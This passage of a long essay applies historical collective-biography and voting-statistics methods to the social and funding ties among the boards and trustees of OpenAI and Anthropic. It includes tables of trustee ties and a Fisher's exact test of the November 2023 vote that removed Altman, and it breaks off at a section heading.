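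Namier also tested the most cynical explanation, that ministers bought their majority with secret money. He went through the Duke of Newcastle's surviving accounts of the government's secret service fund and concluded that it was "a small rivulet" and "not nearly as dirty as generally supposed", as the historian Keith Thomas quotes him in The New York Review of Books. A magazine writer summarised in Papers Past's *Politics Long Ago* agreed when the book came out that earlier writers had greatly overrated both the size of the fund and the corruption it caused. Kinship, patronage and local influence explained far more, and most of that was out in the open. Anyone studying AI developers therefore can't assume that a member is independent just because there was no secret payment.

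### Butterfield, Stone and the defenders

Herbert Butterfield, a Cambridge historian, attacked the method in *George III and the Historians* (1957). According to The Spectator's *Nastier Under Scrutiny* (1957), he accused Namier and his followers of noticing only the manipulative side of politics and of treating people with their own ambitions and ideas as "automata". If an MP voted against taxing the American colonies, for example, a follower of Namier would check whether his patron had quarrelled with the minister. Butterfield would also ask whether the MP thought the tax was wrong.

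Namier had rather invited this criticism by comparing political ideas to a libretto, often a poor one, and the emotions underneath to the music. But he conceded that the terms in which people explain their actions are "of supreme importance". Keith Thomas thinks Namier's real mistake was to underrate how far the assumptions of an age shape what people think it sensible to do, which is close to Hofstadter's objection to Beard.

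John Owen, one of Namier's followers, replied to Butterfield that "the counting of heads does not necessarily mean the discounting of ideas." Peter Thomas agrees, and notes that later historians were able to discuss policy and principle within Namier's framework. That is a fair defence of the method, but a list of cousins and patrons contains no evidence about ideas, so that evidence has to come from other sources.

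In 1956 Robert Walcott applied Namier's method to the reign of Queen Anne, half a century before Namier's Parliament, and described its politics as a matter of family connections and personal followings. Geoffrey Holmes wrote *Politics in the Age of Anne* (1967) to refute him, and found that members had in fact divided into Whigs and Tories. Members had family ties in both periods, but the ties seem to have mattered much more to politics in Namier's. According to Keith Thomas, historians now regard that period, the early 1760s, as highly untypical. So the existence of ties can't establish their importance, and a researcher has to test that separately for each group.

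Stone, who used the method himself, made a related criticism in his 1971 essay on it. He said that historians discover two men were related and then write as though this made them act together, when relatives may ignore or detest each other. He also warned that elites are better documented, so historians can easily mistake the people they can trace for the people who mattered. Even for elites, the gaps in the records can be large. *Prosopography and seventeenth-century England* describes sources that are copious but "extremely uneven", with superb main state papers but many counties' court records missing.

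Defenders of the method have a good answer to the complaint that it treats people as automata. Keats-Rohan, in *Biography, Identity and Names*, quotes a historian of Byzantium who says the method studies details about individuals in aggregate while preserving each person's individuality. This is true as long as the facts stay attached to names, but less true when a researcher reports only that, say, 60% of a board had a certain background.

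Namier spent his last years on the *History of Parliament*, a huge biographical dictionary of members. Dobson (1994), in *Members Only*, observes that scholars admire the volumes but remain acutely uncertain about their purpose. The purpose of a collective biography for AI developers is easier to state. It is to find out who chose the drafters and members, and whether that choice affected the safety provisions.

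Stone's warning about records applies here in an unusual way, because effective altruists write so much about themselves. Their funders publish grants, their charities list staff, and their members argue online under their own names. Venture capitalists don't publish lists of their social contacts. Any count from public sources will therefore make effective altruism look more important than an equally strong network of investors or college friends.

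### A seat on OpenAI's board

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy awarded OpenAI $30 million over three years. Most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. OpenAI has said its nonprofit received about $130.5 million in total donations, so this grant was nearly a quarter of the total.

As part of the arrangement, Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, was to oversee its work on safety and governance. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing a partnership. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from influencing OpenAI's approach to safety, and less from the work it funded. Namier would have recorded Karnofsky's board seat as one with a patron.

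He would have been even more interested in the disclosures at the end of the page. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, whom he married that August, according to the encyclopedia article *Holden Karnofsky*. So when OpenAI published its Charter in 2018, Dario Amodei, who had written most of it, was the brother-in-law of Karnofsky, a director whose job was to oversee safety. Open Philanthropy stopped publishing such disclosures by default later in 2017, and outsiders have had much less information about these ties since.

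Open Philanthropy's grant didn't cause OpenAI's decision to publish less. OpenAI had originally wanted to distribute AI as widely as possible, whereas Open Philanthropy thought that developers might need to keep some breakthroughs secret. The Charter warned that safety and security concerns would lead OpenAI to publish less. But Open Philanthropy quotes a statement from before Karnofsky took his seat, in which OpenAI already expected to create formal processes for keeping technologies private when there were safety concerns. Karnofsky's friends at OpenAI may have influenced the change, as Amodei had worked there since 2016.

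The friendships may not even explain why OpenAI got the money, because a funder with no friends there might well have made the same choice. Open Philanthropy wanted to be closely involved with an organisation that was working towards transformative AI, did leading research and employed top researchers. It thought only OpenAI and DeepMind fitted well, and Google already owned DeepMind.

### The directors of November 2023

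By November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit had six directors: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy before joining the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank that Jason Matheny had founded in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who had joined OpenAI's board in 2018, was a trustee of the British arm of Effective Ventures, the charity that housed many of the effective altruism movement's main organisations. Both women sat on the advisory board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that began in Oxford. In 2023 McCauley took a part-time post at the RAND Corporation, the policy research institute that Matheny by then ran.

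Two of the six directors had ties to effective altruism, if a tie means a job or trusteeship at an effective altruist organisation or one that Open Philanthropy largely funded. A slightly looser definition that includes business ties to Moskovitz, the movement's largest donor, adds D'Angelo. He was Facebook's chief technology officer in its early years, when Moskovitz worked there, and later joined the board of Asana, Moskovitz's software company. People seldom describe D'Angelo as an effective altruist, but he had a closer connection to Moskovitz than many of the movement's members do.

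The same exercise works for Altman's side. He became president of Y Combinator in 2014. D'Angelo's company, Quora, went through its programme that summer, and Brockman had been chief technology officer of Stripe, which Y Combinator had also backed. D'Angelo therefore belongs to both networks, and his connections give no reason to expect him to favour either.

Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) reports that D'Angelo is the only one of the directors who removed Altman to have kept his seat. His newer colleagues include Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who ran the Gates Foundation, Paul Nakasone, who led the National Security Agency, and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's general counsel. They have few public connections with effective altruism. Jacob Trefethen, a member of the foundation's staff, has a clearer one, since he previously directed more than $500 million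 of science and health grants at Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving). A count of former Open Philanthropy employees would include him, but the foundation hired him to spend money on curing diseases, so his old job is weak evidence of OpenAI's attitude to dangerous AI.

### The Amodeis, Karnofsky and Christiano

The closest ties at Anthropic are between relatives. Dario Amodei runs the company, and according to Anthropic's S-1, his sister Daniela is president and chair of the board.

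Karnofsky joined them in January 2025. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported that Anthropic had hired him without announcing it, as a member of the technical staff helping to shape its safety strategy. He helps to write the Responsible Scaling Policy, and his wife chairs the board that approves it. An outsider might worry that, if the policy is too lax, she will be slow to criticise his work. Yet Karnofsky had been funding work on AI safety for years before Anthropic existed, so the company had an obvious reason to hire him regardless of his marriage.

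Christiano's career connects even more of these institutions. From 2017 to 2021 he led alignment research at OpenAI, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and in 2023 became one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Trust. He left the Trust in April 2024 to head AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. In 2026 he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board while still a senior adviser at the institute's successor. The OpenAI Foundation says that in his government role he will take no part in matters concerning OpenAI, or in any evaluations of models.

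In less than three years, Christiano has held positions in the governance of both rivals and in the government body that tests their models. A follower of Namier might conclude that a small circle shares out these offices, but Christiano's expertise could also explain the appointments. He helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that most developers have used to train chatbots, and both companies might have chosen him even without the connections he made by sharing a house. Very few people have comparable expertise in alignment, which is a reason to expect the same names to keep appearing.

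### Anthropic's trustees, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic announced the Trust's first five members in September 2023 and said that its board had chosen them after a year of searching and interviewing. They were:

- Jason Matheny, chief executive of RAND
- Kanika Bahl, who ran Evidence Action, a global health charity
- Neil Buddy Shah, who ran the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chaired the Trust
- Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center
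- Zach Robinson, interim head of Effective Ventures in the United States

Their earlier jobs and funders connect them more closely than these titles suggest. Robinson had been Open Philanthropy's chief of staff. Shah had been a managing director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Karnofsky co-founded and from which Open Philanthropy grew. All five ran organisations that had received money from Open Philanthropy or on GiveWell's recommendation. The four-member board that chose them included the two Amodeis and Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy.

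Almost everyone in the group has since left. Matheny left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, according to AI Lab Watch, and Christiano left four months later. Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, joined in 2025. In January 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that Bahl and Robinson had finished their terms and that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, was joining. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July. Cuéllar left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports that Stubbs filled one of the two empty seats in October, leaving Shah, Fontaine, Bernanke and Stubbs as members and one seat vacant.

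The existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic". Nobody outside knows how much the consultation matters. In Anthropic's announcement of his appointment, Fontaine mentioned his conversations with Dario and Daniela Amodei, so the founders at least meet some of the candidates. Shah is the only trustee who has served during every new appointment, and Anthropic's board chose him.

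### Counting the trustees' ties

The table compares the first trustees with those of October 2026. The middle columns cover two different links to Open Philanthropy and GiveWell, which the table treats as one institution because they share an origin. The last column covers posts in the US government or on bodies that advise it.

Counting shared ties means checking whether both trustees in each possible pair have a given link. A group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so five trustees form 10 pairs and four form 6.

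| Trustee | Worked for or advised Open Philanthropy or GiveWell | Ran an organisation that either had supported | Held a US government or advisory post |
|---|---|---|---|
| **September 2023** | | | |
| Matheny | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bahl | No | Yes | No |
| Shah | Yes | Yes | No |
| Christiano | Yes | Yes | No |
| Robinson | Yes | Yes | No |
| *Pairs with a shared tie, out of 10* | *3* | *10* | *0* |
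| **October 2026** | | | |
| Shah | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fontaine | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bernanke | No | No | Yes |
| Stubbs | No | No | Yes |
| *Pairs with a shared tie, out of 6* | *0* | *1* | *3* |

How closely connected the first trustees were depends on which ties are counted. If running an organisation with the same funder counts, every pair had a tie. If only working for or advising the funder counts, three of the ten pairs did, provided GiveWell and Open Philanthropy are treated as one institution. Separating them removes Shah's ties to Christiano and Robinson, leaving only one pair with a tie. No pair shared a government tie, because only Matheny had held a government post.

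Still, both columns on Open Philanthropy and GiveWell show a decline. Ties through them fell from 3 of 10 pairs to none in one column and from all 10 pairs to 1 of 6 in the other, while ties through government rose from none to half. The Trust lost most of its links to one philanthropic network and gained links to Washington. This conclusion is much safer than any claim about how close the trustees were at a particular date.

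None of these ties shows that two people knew each other. The federal government employs millions of people, and Stubbs is in the last column only because he belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government on defence and technology. He and Bernanke may never have met before joining the Trust. Open Philanthropy was one of very few large funders of AI safety, so two people in that field could easily have shared it as a donor without ever speaking to each other. A shared house is a far stronger tie than a shared funder and should count for more, but there is no obvious rule for how much more, and different weights would give different answers.

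If the worry is that trustees will defer to management, their ties to the founders matter more than their ties to one another. Christiano stands out among the first five trustees because he was Dario Amodei's former colleague and housemate. Robinson had worked at Open Philanthropy while Daniela Amodei's husband helped to run it. The current trustees have much weaker connections. Jared Kaplan, another co-founder, took his doctorate in physics at Harvard while Stubbs was teaching in the department, though this doesn't show that they ever spoke. Bernanke taught at Princeton, where Dario Amodei later earned his doctorate, but he had left for the Federal Reserve years before Amodei arrived, so a computer that matched institutions without dates would wrongly record a tie between them.

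Cuéllar may be the trustee who would have interested Namier most, but he isn't in the table because he joined after the first date and left before the second. In 2024 Karnofsky was a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank that Cuéllar led as president. Karnofsky went from there to Anthropic, and Cuéllar joined the Trust a year later. Comparing two dates can easily miss a trustee like him, and there have been so few trustees that it is worth listing them all in sequence.

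### Did the network choose its own?

The ties best support the claim about selection. Karnofsky's seat at OpenAI came with a grant from the organisation he ran. Anthropic's first five trustees all had some link to effective altruism, a network that included the president's husband and one of the four directors who chose the trustees. All five may have been excellent candidates, but people outside that network would have been unlikely to choose only trustees with links to it.

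The trustees, however, seem to have looked outside their own circle when choosing directors. When Jay Kreps joined Anthropic's board in 2024, the remaining trustees were Shah, Bahl and Robinson, all with links to Open Philanthropy or GiveWell. They could have chosen another effective altruist, but they picked Kreps, the co-founder of a data software company. A year later the Trust added Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix. In April 2026 it appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that the Trust's appointees now made up a majority of the board.

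These choices disappointed some people who had wanted the network to have more influence. Ewan Kingston, who teaches business ethics, repeated an earlier complaint by Zach Stein-Perlman that the Trust had lost its two AI safety experts, Matheny and Christiano, and was putting people from outside the field on the board. He thought the trustees at the time, Shah, Fontaine and Bernanke, represented foreign policy and economic disruption well, but the danger of losing control of AI much less well. The addition of Stubbs, an astrophysicist, hardly changes that balance.

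Two things might explain the change. Anthropic may have needed people whom investors and officials would trust, which would fit the idea that a safety provision serves as reassurance. Bernanke joined the month after the company confidentially filed to go public, and Kahn reported Stubbs's appointment five days before the S-1 appeared. The trustees give another reason. When Cuéllar joined, Shah said that the Trust needed people who understood the balance of power between nations, because AI was becoming a factor in it. Either reason could have led to the same appointments, so their timing suggests the first explanation but doesn't establish it.

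### People who were worried anyway

The ties may not have caused the safety provisions, because concern about AI could have produced both. People who worry about AI read the same authors, apply for the same jobs and become friends. When some of them start a company, they write safety clauses into its charter and invite people they know to enforce them. Every connection in this section could therefore exist without having affected any charter.

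Some of the dates support this. In June 2016 Dario Amodei, Christiano, Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, and three co-authors published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on how AI systems might cause harm by accident. This was nine months before Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI and four and a half years before Anthropic was founded. Open Philanthropy also gave "shared values" as a reason for the partnership, and said that its staff already knew people at OpenAI.

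The best test would be someone who shared the worry about AI but had no social ties to the movement. Bernanke, who had spent his career in economics and central banking, comes fairly close. As Kingston notes, he endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares which argues that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. If the Trust wanted him partly for that view, it was selecting for belief. But it may mainly have wanted a famous former chair of the Federal Reserve, and one case can't settle the question.

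But ties can also create the worry about AI. In 2012 Karnofsky published a long critique of the Singularity Institute, then the best-known charity concerned with dangerous AI. By 2016 he had publicly changed his mind about the importance of the problem and made it one of Open Philanthropy's priorities. Dario Amodei and Christiano were advising Open Philanthropy by early 2017. They may have persuaded him, or he may have sought them out because he was already half persuaded. If they persuaded him, the network would help explain his beliefs and, through them, what he did on OpenAI's board.

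The counter-reading therefore differs less from Namier's approach than it first appears. People in a network can pass on ideas as well as favours, and Butterfield's complaint was that Namier looked mostly for favours.

### From selection to motive and effect

The ties are much weaker evidence about motive. One explanation set out earlier was that drafters create offices for their friends. The Trust partly fits this, because its members choose their own successors and the first trustees came largely from the founders' wider circle. But the rewards were modest. Anthropic says that trustees are paid only for their time and service, and four of the first five had left by January 2026. The founders also gave up the power to elect most of the company's directors to create these places, which is a lot to give up as a favour to a few acquaintances.

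The network also does not explain why the clauses differ. The same small circle included people who worked on OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which promises to stop competing with a rival and help it, and people who designed Anthropic's Trust, which contains no such promise. If the ties had determined what the charters said, we would expect them to be more alike. The ties may explain why both companies had safety provisions, but a shared worry about AI safety would explain that equally well.

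Cuéllar's case suggests a risk that the rule against trustees owning shares doesn't address. He owned no part of Anthropic while he was a trustee, and he took a senior job there seven months after becoming one. He probably didn't join with the job in mind, since he had been planning to run a research centre at Stanford when he was appointed, and nothing suggests that the prospect of the job influenced his conduct as a trustee. But a trustee who hoped for a job at the company could have a reason to please it, much as Namier's office-holders supported the government because of the posts they held.

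The other trustees look more like Namier's independents. In *Country Gentlemen in Parliament 1750-1783*, Namier wrote that these members thought the government was the King's, so it was not Parliament's job to provide one. They felt a duty to support it "as long as they honestly could", and judged particular questions as a jury would. They were not corrupt, and most wanted nothing from the ministers they supported.

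Distinguished outsiders with careers elsewhere might easily take the same view of a company's founders. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it did not expect the Trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy, and that the Trust would focus mainly on extreme events. A trustee who agreed could support management for years without being anyone's friend or owing anyone a favour. This would be a problem if the company approached an extreme event through a series of ordinary commercial decisions, none of which seemed serious enough to justify opposing management.

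## Statistical tests: do interests and ties predict how members vote?

A biography can show that a member had a reason to vote a certain way, but most people have several reasons, some of which conflict. Statisticians deal with this by comparing many votes by many people. Economists began doing this for Beard's delegates in the 1980s, and others have done it for the directors of ordinary companies. No AI developer has published enough votes for anyone to do the same, and the one AI board vote whose split is public involved only six people.

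### How economists worked out the delegates' votes

The Philadelphia Convention recorded each state's vote but not each delegate's. A state's delegates decided its vote by majority.

Forrest McDonald, Beard's critic, worked out individual votes for 16 of the Convention's several hundred roll calls. If a state with three delegates present voted yes, and the surviving notes show that one favoured the motion and another opposed it, the third must have voted yes to make a majority. If the notes don't record any of the three delegates' positions, at least two must have voted yes, but we can't identify them.

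The economists Robert McGuire and Robert Ohsfeldt combined votes of this kind with data on the delegates' property. They called their 1984 article, *Economic Interests and the American Constitution*, the first rigorous statistical test of Beard's thesis. A second article, *An Economic Model of Voting Behaviour over Specific Issues* (1986), analyzed the issues one at a time and covered up to 53 delegates. It excluded George Wythe and William Churchill Houston, who had left too early for McDonald to assign them any votes. Some of the others were away for particular roll calls, so McGuire and Ohsfeldt ran the analysis both with and without estimates of the absent men's votes.

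Later researchers have been more cautious about what the records can support. Dougherty and Heckelman (2009), in *Delegate Votes on 28 Motions at the United States Constitutional Convention, 1787*, covered McDonald's 16 motions and 12 more. They could recover the votes of about 25 delegates per motion, or 60% of the average attendance of 42. Even this required them to assume that a delegate never changed his mind on an issue, which let them infer a vote from a speech made in a different year.

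Dougherty and Heckelman (2016) dropped that assumption in a larger collection, *Delegate Positions on All Substantive Roll Calls at the United States Constitutional Convention, 1787*, and accepted only evidence they could connect to a particular roll call. They found 5,121 positions on 620 motions, just over eight per motion.

Many of the votes in the early studies are therefore educated guesses. Random errors would mostly hide a real pattern, so they are not a reason to dismiss a positive result. But inferring delegates' votes from their state's total can make the delegates look more alike than they were, which would exaggerate the influence of anything they shared, such as their constituents.

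### Reading a coefficient

McGuire and Ohsfeldt needed to separate interests that often occurred together. Delegates who owned many slaves came mostly from the South, for example, so a simple count can't distinguish the effect of owning slaves from the effect of representing a southern state. A regression estimates the effect of one characteristic among people who are alike in the other recorded ways. For yes-or-no votes, they used a version called logit:

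*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *b*₁*X*₁ + *b*₂*X*₂ + …))

Here *P* is the probability that a delegate votes yes, each *X* is a fact about the delegate (such as whether he owned slaves or how far he lived from navigable water), and each *b* is a coefficient estimated from the data. The constant *a* determines *P* when every *X* is zero.

As an invented example, suppose owning slaves has a coefficient of −1.1 for voting yes on a motion to strengthen the national government. Because e^−1.1 is about 0.33, a slaveowner's odds of voting yes would be a third of those of a delegate who owned no slaves but was alike in every other recorded way. If the delegate without slaves had a 60% chance of voting yes, the slaveowner's chance would be 33%.

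The same coefficient matters much less for someone whose mind is nearly made up. It would lower a 50% chance to 25%, but a 95% chance only to 86%. When economists say that interests affected votes "at the margin", they mean that an interest could decide a wavering delegate's vote but would hardly affect a committed delegate. Because a delegation could be as small as three, one wavering delegate could sometimes decide his state's vote.

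McGuire and Ohsfeldt's clearest result concerned slavery. Their 1986 article found that delegates who owned slaves, or represented people who did, were more likely to oppose measures that favoured a national form of government. Their 1984 article found that slaveowners also tended to oppose the Constitution when other interests were held constant. Beard had considered that slaveowners might oppose it, but expected their financial interests and fear of slave revolts to outweigh their reasons for doing so. The results therefore supported his general idea but not his expectation about slaveowners, who held one of the most valuable kinds of property in the country.

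McGuire combined this research with new analysis in a 2003 book, *To Form a More Perfect Union*, which covers both the Philadelphia Convention and the state conventions. Russell Sobel, who reviewed it for the Independent Institute, reports that the framers' behaviour was significantly correlated with their holdings of debt, their ownership of slaves, and how commercial their local communities were. Personal interests played a bigger role in the Constitution's specific content than in its overall design. For company charters, this suggests looking for self-interest in the details of who may amend a clause before looking for it in the decision to have a safety mission at all.

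The 1984 article concedes that its measures of political philosophy may not represent it well. If slaveowners also held different beliefs about government that the data don't capture, the regression will attribute the influence of those beliefs to slave ownership. This is a statistical version of Hofstadter's objection, and a larger sample wouldn't remove it.

McGuire and Ohsfeldt also tried more than twenty combinations of variables for each issue, which makes a striking result more likely to appear by chance. They partly addressed this by highlighting the effects that stayed significant in every combination. The direction of the significant effects was stable for most issues but less so for the last three.

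### What survived re-analysis

Heckelman and Dougherty (2007), in *An Economic Interpretation of the Constitutional Convention of 1787 Revisited*, noted that every statistical study of the delegates' votes had used McDonald's 16 roll calls, so an error in his list would have affected all of those studies. They removed the delegates who had not been present, inferred the votes again from the original sources, and tried different subsets of the roll calls. They also redrew the constituencies to account for districts within states.

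Delegates' personal interests still influenced their votes, but their constituents' interests had less influence than earlier studies had claimed. This is what one would expect if inference from state totals had exaggerated the constituents' influence.

*Analyzing the Delegate Voting at the Constitutional Convention* (2011), by the law professor Josh Blackman, reproduces results from a study that placed the delegates along a single line according to their votes. Owning slaves or private securities helped to predict a delegate's position, but owning public securities, which Beard had searched for in the Treasury's ledgers, did not. One of the best predictors was whether the delegate was an Anti-Federalist, but Anti-Federalists were opponents of the Constitution, so this predictor is nearly a measure of the votes themselves.

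The answer also depends on what was being voted on. Pope and Treier (2015), in *Voting for a founding*, modelled the first two months of the Convention, using every state vote and some individual ones. Economic interests mattered a great deal, but each mattered only on certain subjects, such as representation or the powers of the states. Highkin (2019), in *Delegate Voting at the 1787 Constitutional Convention*, an undergraduate thesis, looked at delegates who broke with the majority of their own state. Slaves, distance from navigable water and public securities all helped to predict these breaks, and their effects changed after the delegates settled how the states would be represented in Congress. So even public securities may have mattered at certain points.

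Economists and historians still describe the outcome differently. McGuire wrote in an email, published in The Dangerous Economist's *Wall Street Journal Book Review Is Wrong About The Beard Thesis* (2009), that economic historians had accepted for nearly three decades that interests mattered in a broad sense. Graber observes that no contemporary scholar thinks Beard correctly identified the two sides. Both views can be right. *US Constitutional Convention* (Dougherty and Rossier, 2025) describes later work as finding that personal and constituent interests influenced votes at the margin, rather than the conflict between two economic factions that Beard described.

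Establishing even this much took dozens of delegates and many roll calls. A researcher studying whether ties affect company directors has far more people to examine.

### Friends on company boards

Stock exchanges generally treat directors as independent if they have no significant financial or family ties to the company or its management. Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Seoyoung Kim thought this definition overlooked friendship. In *It Pays to Have Friends* (2009), they studied America's 100 largest companies from 1996 to 2005 and recorded what each director had in common with the chief executive, such as a university, military service, a home region or a mutual acquaintance on another board. They counted directors with at least two of these links as socially dependent.

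Hwang and Kim found that 87% of the boards were independent by the usual definition, but only 62% were when they also counted social ties. The boards that were independent only by the usual definition paid their chief executives roughly $3 million a year more and were less likely to dismiss them for poor results.

These results are averages, and the ties are indirect, so two people from Ohio who both studied economics may dislike each other. Chief executives with many connections may also be better at their jobs, or choose companies that pay well.

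Cesare Fracassi and Geoffrey Tate tried to rule out some of these alternatives in *External Networking and Internal Governance* (2012), a study of companies in the S&P 1500 share index. They found that powerful chief executives were more likely to get directors with whom they already had ties, so a simple comparison could confuse the effect of the ties with the effect of the chief executive's power. They therefore looked at what happened when directors died or retired, since these departures usually have little to do with how the company is doing. Ties between directors and the chief executive reduced the company's value, especially where shareholders had few other protections. Companies with more such ties also made more acquisitions that destroyed value.

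Kelly Shue's *Executive Networks and Firm Policies* (2013) uses an even better source of random variation. Harvard Business School used to assign students to sections at random, so members of a section had no more in common beforehand than other classmates did. Shue found that companies run by people from the same section later made more similar decisions, particularly on executive pay and acquisitions. The effect was more than twice as strong in the year after an alumni reunion. This is good evidence that friends influence one another, and don't just become friends because they already agree. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano weren't randomly assigned to the house they shared, so their case can't provide this kind of evidence.

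Being appointed under a chief executive may matter as much as knowing one. In *Co-opted Boards* (2014), Jeffrey Coles, Naveen Daniel and Lalitha Naveen measured the share of directors who had joined after the chief executive took office. As that share rose, boards became less likely to dismiss chief executives for bad results and paid them more. By this measure, an outsider with no previous tie to the founders could still be a weak supervisor. All of Anthropic's directors other than the two Amodeis joined under Dario Amodei, though the Trust, which has no equivalent in the study, chose several of them.

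Friendship can also help a board. In *Costs and Benefits of Friendly Boards during Mergers and Acquisitions* (2015), Breno Schmidt found that investors reacted better to takeovers by companies with friendly boards when the chief executive most needed advice, and worse when the chief executive most needed supervision. A chief executive may tell a friend about a problem that they would hide from a stranger. This is a serious argument for some ties between a safety committee and managers, because the committee depends on managers to report what went wrong in testing.

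Nearly all these studies measure what a whole board did, because American companies seldom disclose how each director voted. China's stock exchanges, however, require listed companies to publish the votes of independent directors. Juan Ma and Tarun Khanna used these records in *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards* (2016) and found that directors were more likely to dissent after the chairman who had appointed them left, and during their own last 60 days on the board. Both results fit Namier's account of politics, since they suggest that gratitude, or the hope of reappointment, keeps some directors quiet.

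The company studies therefore make it likely that ties affect boards in general. But they cover pay, dismissals and takeovers, where success is fairly easy to measure, and none covers a decision to delay a dangerous product.

### Six directors and one dismissal

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman as chief executive, removed him as a director, and removed Greg Brockman as chairman. Four of the six directors supported this: Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, and the three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They acted without the other two directors, Altman and Brockman, so counting those two as votes against is an inference, though an easier one than most of McDonald's.

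All three outside directors voted for removal, compared with one of the three who worked at OpenAI. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this lopsided if being an outsider had nothing to do with the vote.

Four "yes" votes can fall among six directors in 15 ways, since 6!/(4! × 2!) = 15. All three outsiders vote yes in 3 of them, because the fourth yes can come from any of the three insiders. If the votes fell at random, the probability of this pattern would therefore be 3/15, or 0.20. Researchers usually require 0.05 or less before they treat a pattern as more than chance.

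No trait of the directors could have reached that threshold. Even if exactly four directors shared a trait and they were the four who voted for removal, the probability would be 1/15, or 0.067. The table shows the results for several traits that a follower of Beard or Namier might suggest.

| Trait | Directors who had it | With the trait, for removal | Without the trait, for removal | One-sided probability |
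|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside director | D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0.20 |
| Job or trusteeship in effective altruism | McCauley, Toner | 2 of 2 | 2 of 4 | 0.40 |
| The same, or a business tie to Moskovitz | D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0.20 |
| No career tie to Y Combinator | McCauley, Sutskever, Toner | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0.20 |
| No direct stake in OpenAI | Altman, D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner | 3 of 4 | 1 of 2 | 0.60 |
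| A trait that matched the vote perfectly | Hypothetical | 4 of 4 | 0 of 2 | 0.067 |

The wider definition of effective altruist ties picks out the same three people as outsider status, so this vote can't be used to distinguish the two explanations. Having no Y Combinator tie predicts the vote equally well but picks out a different three. If Altman's small indirect interest counts as a stake, the p-value for owning no stake falls from 0.60 to 0.20, because the directors without a stake are then the three outsiders.

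Six people are too few to reveal even a large effect, so we can't conclude that ties had none. Larger groups can have the same problem. Beard listed 40 of the 55 delegates as holding public securities, including five of the six who left or refused to sign and then fought ratification. By the same test, the probability that at least five of those six would hold securities by chance is 0.47.

The OpenAI vote has a more basic problem. Altman and Brockman were the targets, and people rarely vote for their own removal. The other four members all voted for removal, so there is no disagreement among them for any trait to explain.

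### What the directors have said since

In an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had been waiting until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. Three directors, Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd, had left earlier in 2023, which reduced the board from nine to six and made four votes enough for a majority.

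This is better evidence that ties mattered than anything in the table. Sutskever worked out from people's relationships how they would probably vote, much as Namier did, and acted on his estimate. He had sat on the board with the departed directors for years and thought friendship would decide the result, though this doesn't prove he was right about them.

Sutskever's own vote is hard to explain by personal ties. He had officiated at Brockman's wedding, held at OpenAI's office, but voted to remove him as chairman. Over the following weekend, according to The Wall Street Journal, Brockman's wife pleaded with Sutskever to change his mind. By Monday he had said publicly that he regretted his part in the board's actions and had signed the staff's letter demanding Altman's return. His reversal suggests that the friendship may have had some effect, which an analyst who recorded only the Friday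 vote would miss.

Ties also affected what the directors knew. Sutskever had sent the three outsiders a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. He testified that most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and that he had not checked some of the claims with the people involved. If the four directors relied on the same memo, their votes were not independent, as Fisher's test assumes, and the evidence is even weaker than the test result indicates.

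The directors' accounts do not make the vote a straightforward test of safety either. In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. But she also said that the directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up fund. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for the new board. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the review found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concern about product safety or the pace of development. The board that published the summary had reinstated Altman and had an interest in that finding. Still, even Toner's account is mostly about whether the board could believe what Altman told it.

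One part of Sutskever's testimony fits a network explanation much better. He recalled that within a day or so of the dismissal, the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. He remembered being unhappy about the idea and thought Toner was the most supportive. Toner was connected to the Amodeis through Open Philanthropy. But OpenAI's 2018 Charter already allowed for helping a safety-conscious rival, so a director who had never met the Amodeis could have supported the merger on principle. The testimony is also one participant's memory, two years later, of a chaotic weekend.

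### The staff letter and the share sale

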